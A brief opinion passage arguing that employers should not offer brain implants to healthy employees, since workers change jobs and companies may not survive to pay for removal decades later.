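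Employers should not offer brain implants to healthy employees, even those who volunteer. An employee might change jobs five times and still have the device, and few companies could promise to still exist and pay for its removal thirty years later.
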